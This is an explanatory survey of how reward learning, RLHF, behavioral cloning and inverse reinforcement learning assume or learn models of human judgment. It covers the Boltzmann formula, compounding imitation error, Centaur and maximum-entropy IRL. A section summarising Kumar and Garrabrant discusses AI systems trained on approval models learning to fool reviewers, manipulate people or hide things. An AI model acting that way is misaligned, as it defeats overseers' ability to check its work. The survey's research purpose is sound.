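# Where models of human judgment are built into reward learning, RLHF and debate

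## What counts as a model of human judgment in a training method

In reward learning, an AI system infers its goal from what people do, choose or approve, instead of having designers write the goal down in full. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. People compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Debate is a related proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who won.

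Reward learning, RLHF and debate all need an assumption about how people's behavior relates to what they want. If a person picks answer A over answer B, A may be the better answer, or it may only look better to someone in a hurry. The designers have to decide how to interpret that choice, and they do so with a human model, which is any part of the method that predicts or assumes what a person would do, choose or approve.

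### Three kinds of human model

Suppose a household robot has to cross a living room with a rug in the middle. The robot's policy is the rule that gives each possible step a probability at each point in the room, and training changes that rule. A reward function scores whole routes, perhaps adding points for reaching the far door and subtracting points for stepping on the rug or dirtying it. Nobody can write down exactly what the owner cares about, so the robot has to learn it from her. She can be a demonstrator, crossing the room herself while the robot records her route as a demonstration. Or she can be a rater, someone who scores or compares a system's outputs. In that role, she might make a comparison by watching two routes and picking the one she likes better.

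An explicit human model is a formula or assumption that the designers write down. A crude example is "The owner always takes the best route." A learned human model is a network fitted to data about people's actions or verdicts, such as one trained on thousands of past comparisons to predict which of two routes the owner would pick. RLHF usually contains such a network, called a reward model because its output serves as the reward. Learned models tend to contain an explicit one, since the designers need a formula to connect the network's scores with the recorded choices.

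An emergent human model is a representation of people that a trained system forms without anyone building it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for one in three open language models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, such as their gender, education and continent. They then compressed the model's internal activity into 128 numbers, from which a second copy of the model could reproduce the answers without seeing the conversation. Finally, they edited the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting them from one value of an attribute towards another flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random shift of the same size, but it also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes.

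The editing matters because reading a model's internal activity would be much weaker evidence on its own. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits an earlier experiment in which simple classifiers predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 91% to 98%. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations, with no language model involved, reached 92% to 98%. The earlier accuracies therefore cannot establish that Llama had formed a model of its user, though they don't rule it out.

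### Boltzmann rationality

Most explicit human models come down to one formula. A person who faces a set of options C picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

Here r(c) is the reward of the option by the person's own lights, and β is a number for how reliably she picks better options over worse ones. The assumption that people choose in this way goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

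P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))),

so only the difference in reward matters. (This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual starting point for learning from comparisons.)

Suppose the way around the rug is worth 1 more to the owner than the way across. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so she picks the way around 50% of the time. She picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. A reward difference of 3 at β = 1 would also give 95%, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference or chooses with little randomness.

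To learn from her, the robot applies the formula in reverse. Suppose it starts with even odds that the detour is worth 1 more to her than the short cut or 1 less. If she takes the detour and the designers have set β to 1, the robot's probability that she minds the rug should rise from 50% to 73%, and a second detour would raise it to 88%. With β at 3, one detour raises it to 95%. With β at 0, the robot learns nothing however many detours she takes. So β sets how much weight the robot puts on what people do.

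Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. If the designers know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average, many probability distributions fit. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, so it assumes the least beyond what the designers know. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. In the rug example, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of just under 0.05 gives β = 3.

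Jeon and colleagues conclude that bounded rationality of this sort is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that Boltzmann rationality does not capture bounded rationality, because a person who followed the formula exactly would have to estimate the reward of every option perfectly. Both seem right about different things. The derivation fixes the average size of a person's errors and distributes them so that worse options are always chosen less often. But someone who wrongly believes that the rug is easy to wash will make the same mistake every time, which the formula does not allow for.

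The formula also gives odd results when some options are nearly identical. If the owner has three routes around the rug that differ by a hand's breadth and one route across it, all equally good, the formula gives a 75% probability that she goes around, though she presumably sees only two options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) offers a different formula, in which adding near-duplicates of one option no longer drastically lowers the probability of the other.

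Despite these problems, Boltzmann rationality remains the standard choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard and adds that designers typically use the same β for every rater and comparison.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices

The formula needs a set of options, but it often isn't obvious what the options were. A demonstrator, for example, isn't given a list to choose from. Jeon and colleagues propose a general method called reward-rational choice. The designers first specify the set from which the person chose, whether or not she thought of it as choosing. They then specify a "grounding", which matches each option to the robot behavior it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's route but not a person's shove. The same formula then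 covers very different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What each option stands for | What follows if she never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The route itself | The chosen route is at least as good as the other one |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have taken | The route itself | No other route is better |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new point | No other push would have led to a better route |
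| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the planned route | Stopping is at least as good as carrying on |

For a person who does err, each conclusion in the last column becomes a shift in probability, whose size depends on β.

Jeon and colleagues' rug example shows how much the option set matters. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal rules out every reward function on which treading on the rug is good, but the robot learns nothing from it about the goal. A demonstration also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad, since the demonstrator could have stopped short of it but didn't. The robot learns about the rug from a correction but not about the goal, because every route that a push could have produced ends there. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that it was better to ask for demonstrations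 first and comparisons later, for fine adjustment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the recipe to model several types of feedback.

The designers have to guess the option set, so the human model can be wrong there too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Most of the simulated errors did little damage, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. But in the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set under her true reward, and the robot's estimate moves strongly towards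 the opposite of what she wants.

### The argument for leaving people out

One response to such mistakes is to build better human models. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should also work on methods that don't use them. Their main worry remains even as the models become more accurate.

Kumar and Garrabrant separate what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving of what looks good in the time available. A human model captures these procedures. For example, a very capable AI system might be asked to design a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to reviewers is decent evidence of a good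 design. It is weaker evidence if training has optimized the system against a model of human approval, because the reviewers are then applying much the same test that the system has already learned to pass. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers: the higher the score, the weaker it is as evidence that the student knows the subject.

Some made-up figures illustrate what the argument establishes. Suppose reviewers approve every good design and 10% of the bad ones, and half of a system's designs are good. Approval then raises the chance that a design is good from 50% to 91%. If the system is instead trained on a model of approval, and its bad designs get past the reviewers 80% of the time, approval raises the chance only to 56%. But the human model may also have taught the system what passengers need, so that 90% of its designs are good. An approved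 design is then good 92% of the time, about as often as in the first case, but the review is no longer of much use because it raised the figure by only two points. The engineers have to take the 90% on trust, and if the true figure is much lower, the review will do little to reveal it.

Avoiding human models does not fully remove the problem. Engineers who reject bad designs, fix the system and try again also slowly select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than at every step of training.

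Their second reason is that a bug flipping the sign of a system's goal is likely to lead to a worse outcome if the goal refers to human preferences than if it refers to solving puzzles. A system that knows how people think can also manipulate them or hide things from them more easily. Their more speculative concerns include the possibility that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be capable of suffering.

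Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard the case as decisive, and they concede several difficulties. One is that a system that proves theorems well does not by itself bring about a future that anyone wants, and somebody still has to translate what people want into tasks that make no reference to people. Another is that human models can arise implicitly. A transit network is for passengers, so its specification carries information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. Explicit specifications also tend to omit things people care about, which is much of the reason for learning from people. Finally, modeling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

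Shielding a system from all information about its human supervisors also has a safety drawback, because it rules out supervising how the system reasons. People who check a system's reasoning, and not only its results, put information about themselves into its training.

### Removal and replacement

The first of two questions to ask about any training method is whether, without the human model, it still has a training target that distinguishes good behavior from bad. In Go it does, because the rules determine who has won. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by training on thousands of games between human players. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced as their successor, skipped that step and started from random play against itself. It later won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion. The robot in the living room has no comparable rules to determine whether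 the rug matters, so without the owner's choices, or some assumption about what they mean, it has nothing to aim at.

Removing a human model from the training target also leaves in place any model of people that the system has formed on its own. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that a system trained in a virtual world is much less likely to form such a model than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text, whatever reward they receive afterwards.

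The second question is about replacement: what changes when another human model, an AI or an automatic check takes the place of the original? Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some technical results about debate and similar methods might carry over if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" supplied the feedback instead of a person. A more modest replacement keeps the person and improves the formula. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how errors in the human model carry over to the reward, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have results in both directions. The bad news is that a human model can be as close as one likes to the real person and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof relies on an imaginary person who departs from the model at exactly the actions on record, which is unlikely to happen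 by accident. The good news requires an assumption, strong log-concavity, which roughly rules out people for whom an action loses appeal and then regains it as a reward parameter rises. Under it,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between model and person,

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Halve the gap and the bound halves too. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) also favor better models: wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired the inferred reward far more than the people's irrationality did when the robot had the right model of it.

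Horter and colleagues replace only β. In their version of RLHF, a language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias produced the rater's choice in each comparison. β falls towards 0 as that probability rises, so comparisons that are probably biased have little effect on the learned reward. The researchers trained a system on data that marked the biased answer as preferred in three-quarters of comparisons, and it still picked unbiased answers more often than systems trained without the adjustment. They constructed those preferences from test questions with known answers, so the results don't show how well the method works with real raters. The method also makes the reward depend partly on a language model's estimate of when raters are biased.

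## Behavioral cloning: copying what people do

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to do whatever a demonstrator did in the same situation. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, which means learning from demonstrations, and it needs no reward function. A household robot trained this way learns that its owner usually turns left when she reaches the armchair, without ever estimating how much she minds footprints on the rug.

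### From recordings to a policy

The designers first record pairs of situations and actions, so a walk of 40 steps across the living room yields 40 pairs. They then adjust a network until the recorded actions are as probable as possible under it:

maximize Σ log π(a | s), where the sum runs over every recorded pair (s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. If the owner turned left at the armchair in 8 of 10 recordings, the best-fitting policy turns left there 80% of the time. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss for a recorded action is 0.69 if the policy gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the policy gave it 1%.

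This target contains no β and no set of options, and it doesn't assume that the owner is any good at getting what she wants. If she walks across the rug because she wrongly believes it is easy to wash, the robot will walk across it too. The robot draws no conclusions about her preferences, so it avoids false ones, but it also can't separate her mistakes from her intentions. (Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a goal, which requires those assumptions again.) The policy is still a learned human model. It predicts what she would do, and the robot acts on the prediction.

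Language models are first trained in the same way, so a chatbot is already a learned human model before any rater compares its answers. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat this as a special case of behavioral cloning, with the same training target, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text, so the model copies a group rather than one person, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same target to a smaller collection of example answers, often written by people to show how an assistant should respond. If the examples include reasoning steps, the model learns to imitate those too.

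### Compounding error

A copied policy will sometimes make mistakes. If it departs from what the demonstrator would do on 1% of steps, independently each time, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). These mistakes matter mainly because a mistake can put the policy in a situation that the demonstrator never got into, where it has no examples to go by and is more likely to err again.

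Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this compounding can get. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visits. Over T steps,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The bound has one factor of T because the policy has T chances to leave the demonstrator's path, and another because every remaining step may go wrong once it has left. At one error in 10,000 steps, the bound on extra cost is 1 over 100 steps and 4 over 200. At one error in 100, it is 100 over 100 steps, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

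This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Suppose each output in a sequence of yes-or-no outputs depends on the one before, so that a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for this case. With a 1% error rate, it gives about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100, compared with 1 if mistakes did not carry over.

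More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on a person's steering in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Adding data did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the person's laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a bad position. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against obstacles, and its data contained no examples of getting free.

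Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with behavioral cloning. The copied policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation that arises with the action she would have taken. The designers add these labeled situations to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. This gives the policy examples from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

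DAgger's advantage also depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. If a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches over T steps, its extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs 3 steps to recover, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3. If the first mistake takes the kart over a cliff for good, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. DAgger also requires more of the person than plain copying does, because she has to stay available throughout training and say how she would steer while something else is steering. The method assumes that her answers match what she would really do.

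### When errors need not compound

Foster, Block and Misra revised this pessimistic picture in 2024. Under certain conditions, they showed, plain behavioral cloning does not get worse on longer tasks. Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result for a finite list of N candidate policies and n demonstrations. If a whole run receives a quality score between 0 and 1, then

shortfall in average quality ≤ √(2 ln(N/δ) / n),

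where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 1%, the copy's average score is at most 0.06 below the demonstrator's, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The two results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given, while the newer analysis is about how error over the whole run changes as demonstrations are added. A copy that errs on 1% of steps makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step runs, and under the newer analysis's conditions, enough demonstrations will lower that figure.

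The conditions are demanding, however. Training has to use the logarithmic target above. The range of candidate policies must not grow too much as the task gets longer, which designers can ensure by using the same network at every step. Most importantly, one of the candidates has to match the demonstrator exactly, so there can be no misspecification. Misspecification here comes from a network that is too small or receives too little information, not from a wrong assumption about rationality. For example, if the owner steps around a sleeping cat that the robot's camera can't see, no policy based on the camera can match her.

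Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when this condition fails, cloning can settle on a candidate whose squared distance from the source again grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, even if another candidate closely matches the source. Changing the penalty on each step can't fully fix this, because every objective that adds up penalties step by step has the same limitation. Another way of fitting the policy avoids the problem in principle but is impractical to compute. Language models plausibly fail the condition, since Rohatgi and colleagues give as an example a model of limited capacity trained on all the text on the internet.

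Robots face a further difficulty because they choose from a continuous range of movements rather than a list of tokens. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when a smooth, deterministic policy copies a smooth, deterministic expert, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose way of steering would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

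Some popular techniques in robotics get around the result. With action chunking, the policy commits to several movements at a time, and chunks of 4 or 8 reduced the errors in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But if the system is unstable to begin with, recordings alone are not enough in the worst case, and the learner needs to interact with the expert or the environment.

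### Whether a copy can beat its sources

A model trained to copy people can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 50 million parameters on the written moves of chess games from Lichess, without telling them the rules or showing them the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, then rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish. The first two reached about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it copied.

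The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts that people would. Near temperature 0, it nearly always picks the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest are spread over ten blunders, each less common than the best move. An accurate copy at temperature 1 plays the best move 40% of the time, while one near temperature 0 plays it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a copy at temperature 1 can never beat its best source, because its average result equals its sources' average. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

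So the gain depends on an explicit human model as well as on copying. Anyone who lowers the temperature assumes that people's most common choice is better than their average one. This assumption follows from Boltzmann rationality, under which the best option is always the most likely. For a person who follows the Boltzmann formula, sampling at temperature τ has the same effect as dividing her β by τ. If an owner takes the better route 73% of the time, a robot that copies the owner at a temperature of one third takes it 95% of the time.

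Lowering the temperature doesn't help when people share a mistake. If 40% of players fall for the same trap and only 30% see the best move, the low-temperature model falls for the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their third model's result came from its training games, which contained less diverse moves in common positions. They also caution that their experiment shows that the model removes errors, but gives no evidence that it finds solutions a human expert could not have found.

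Abreu and colleagues tested how far this can go with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, because the experts made different mistakes and the right answer was still the most common. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. A model can also come to know more than any of the people it copies if they write mostly about what they know. It learns law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, so it can be right even where most of the whole group would be wrong. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can surpass its experts by combining facts that no single expert knew together.

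### Centaur, a copy of people in psychology experiments

In some uses, a model should not outperform the people it copies. Centaur, for example, is a language model built to predict what participants in psychology experiments will do, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024), which Nature published as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a dataset they built by transcribing 160 experiments into ordinary language. It contains over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants.

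Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, and it also generalized to new tasks, according to the overview in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts its accuracy at up to 64%. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the participants were, because no model could reach 100% on people who choose partly at random.

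Critics dispute what the fit means. Liu and Ding (2026) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that the model's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. According to Live Science, they argue that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts in its training data instead of responding to what the questions mean. Science (2025) reported objections from cognitive scientists that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. One would expect these failures from a model that started out with abilities people lack and learned to resemble people only where the data required it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for carefully examining the training data before interpreting such a model's performance.

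For reward learning, whether a human model correctly predicts people in new situations matters more than whether it works as a mind does. The shortcut objection is therefore serious, because a shortcut may stop working when the situation changes. A learned model is also not clearly better than an explicit one. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* also describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model, without any fine-tuning, writes formulas for human choice as computer code. These formulas matched or exceeded Centaur, and people can read them.

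### Removing or replacing the demonstrator

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to match recorded human actions. Without those actions it has no training target, because it has no separate reward for distinguishing a good policy from a bad one.

Copying reduces one danger that Kumar and Garrabrant raised, that a system trained to win approval will learn to fool its reviewers. Cloning trains the system to match recorded human behavior, whether or not anyone approves of the result. But people sometimes flatter and mislead each other, and a faithful copy will too.

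The designers can also replace the demonstrator with another AI system. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher is a language model trained on human text, the student learns its model of humans second-hand, including any errors the teacher added. Rohatgi and colleagues give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of misspecification, so the student's own errors may grow as its answers get longer.

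An expert that replaces a human demonstrator need not be based on human behavior. In Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment, the expert was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state, and DAgger worked with it much as it had with the human driver. The resulting policy contained no model of a person. But a Mario stage, like a game of Go, has a built-in definition of success, which the planner could use to choose its actions.

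## Inverse reinforcement learning: assuming how rational the demonstrator is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behavior that scores well on a given reward function. A robot that has learned its owner's goal could pursue it in a house she has never been in, or pursue it more competently than she does. But to infer the goal, the designers have to assume something about how people's goals lead to their actions, which behavioral cloning did not require.

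### A reward of zero fits any behavior

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally, which is the simplest assumption about her rationality. The task is then to find a reward function under which no policy scores higher than hers.

Too many reward functions pass this test. Suppose that every road, turn and destination is worth zero to a driver. Every route then scores zero, so any route she takes is optimal, and recording more of her driving can't rule this reward function out. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behavior doesn't determine the reward.

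Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose the reward function that separates the demonstrator's policy as far as possible from worse ones. Computers can find this function efficiently, and it won't be zero, because a reward of zero would make all policies equally good. But the remedy adds a second assumption about people, that what they do is best by their own standards and by a wide margin. Real demonstrators make mistakes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that maximum margin planning, a later and similar method, has difficulty when no single reward function makes the recorded behavior both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

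### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn how taxi drivers choose their routes. They described each route by a list of counts, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and assumed its reward is a weighted sum of these counts. They then required their model's predicted routes to have the same average counts as the drivers' trips, so if the drivers averaged two left turns per trip, the predicted routes had to as well.

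Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the routes as evenly as the requirement allows. It has the form

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f is the route's list of counts, θ is the list of weights, θ · f is the weighted sum, and Z is the total of exp(θ · f) over all the routes. This is the Boltzmann formula with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights. To fit the weights, a computer raises the weight of any feature that appears more often in the drivers' routes than in the model's, lowers the weight of any that appears less often, and repeats this until the averages match. A reward of zero no longer fits everything, because it now predicts that drivers take every route equally often.

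Treating whole routes as the options changes their probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road goes straight to B and the other leads to a second junction, where it splits in two. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction gives the direct route 50% and the other two 25% each. In such a model, the best route may not be the most probable one.

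The researchers collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 feature counts. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the weights on a fifth of the remainder. They tested the model on the other 7,403 trips, giving it only the start and the destination. On average, the route the model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77% for the model that works junction by junction, 75% for maximum margin planning and 72% for predicting the fastest route. The model got at least 90% of the route right on 53% of trips, ten percentage points more than the fastest-route prediction.

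These predictions are good, but they don't show that the learned weights reflect what the drivers care about. For example, the model learned to penalize each additional road segment as much as 1.4 seconds of travel. Drivers may dislike complicated routes, or they may just find simple ones easier to remember, and either explanation would produce the same trips and the same weight.

### Habit and temptation

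Suppose a driver can take two roads to work, and on 8 of 10 trips she takes the longer one, which passes a bakery. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the best estimate is that the longer road is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than the shorter one. With β = 2, the estimate would be about 0.69. If she valued the two roads equally, these choices would be about 7 times less likely than under the best estimate, so even ten trips are decent evidence that she prefers the longer road, provided the assumption about her rationality is right.

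But she may take the longer road out of habit, because the other one was closed when she started the job. She would then make the same trips whether she loved the bakery or had never noticed it. The record of her trips would be equally likely under every reward function, so a robot that knew she was acting out of habit would learn nothing about her preferences from it.

Or the bakery may tempt her. Say a pastry is worth 3.39 to her while she eats it and −4 later, when she is late and regrets stopping. If she gives the −4 half its weight when she reaches the junction, the stop looks worth 3.39 − 2 = 1.39, and she makes it on 80% of trips. Counted in full, the stop is worth −0.61, so on reflection she would rather take the short road. The robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality has her preference backwards.

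Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of temptation into the human model. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. (The bakery example has k = 1 and d = 1.) This is hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

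Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who change their minds when a temptation is near. A naive person doesn't expect to change her mind. She sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. A sophisticated person expects to give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. Their algorithm compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and raises the probability of those that would have produced the observed walks. Some combinations include false beliefs, since someone may set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

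In one test, an imaginary person eats at the donut store twice and takes the long way to the cafe once. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. If the model leaves out temptation, the algorithm infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the walk to the cafe as random error. Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so it isn't clear that a majority of people would agree, but 54% is close to the algorithm's 59%.

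In another experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the imaginary person choose the cafe rated explanations involving temptation highest. When other participants without this background wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than temptation. People, like the algorithm, seem to need some context to recognize a lapse. Human judgment is also a questionable standard for an algorithm that should eventually help people with choices they find difficult, and Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative as a priority.

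If the robot knows what kind of mistake a person makes, the mistake can even help it learn what she wants. *Human irrationality* gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her behavior doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the reward she prefers, so the robot can infer which one that is.

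### Whether any amount of behavior reveals a goal

A robot could try to distinguish habit from temptation by watching the driver for longer. If she keeps taking the longer road after the bakery closes, habit becomes more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a robot that knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation could not work out what she wants.

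They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. R and p fit the person's behavior if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the robot has observed. But every reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

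To keep things simple, suppose that the driver now always takes the bakery road. All of these pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she plans | What a car that wanted to help her would do |
|---|---|---|
| To take the bakery road | Sensibly | Take the bakery road |
| To avoid the bakery road | Perversely, always doing what she wants least | Take the short road |
| Nothing | By fixed rules that take no account of her wants | Anything |
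| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | Sensibly, but without looking ahead | Make sure that she carries on as before |

Most people would dismiss every explanation except that the driver is sensible and likes the bakery road, probably because the others seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest theory among those that fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

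Adding two minus signs to a program for the true pair gives a program for the perverse driver's pair, so the two pairs are about equally complex. For the driver who wants nothing, the program has to produce her behavior and attach a reward of zero, which takes only a few more symbols than producing the behavior alone. No other pair can be much simpler, because any pair that fits her behavior must contain enough information to produce it.

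Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the true pair is probably much more complex, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the true pair would have to get such details right. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and the order of the questions can change how a person assesses their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that a judgment about someone's rationality contains information that isn't in the behavior. If so, a robot that looks for the simplest explanation will choose an empty explanation over the true one.

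They prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the empty pairs are among the simplest and the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. They acknowledge that it is only a conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the empty ones. They show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behavior. If her brain works by representing goals and planning how to reach them, that program might work the same way. The true pair would then be the simplest, and the empty pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain it. But the brain may not neatly separate what a person wants from how she pursues it.

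This objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair, but that pair is the least worrying in practice, because designers can exclude it by assuming that people get what they want more often than a perverse planner would. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. Habit and temptation are harder cases, because both describe a recognizably sensible person. Choosing between them changes what a helpful car should do, and whether a given lapse counts as a mistake is partly a question of values.

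Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions". They point out that people must share many of these, since they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. So machines may still be able to learn what people want, but their designers have to supply part of the answer, and observing more behavior cannot confirm that part.

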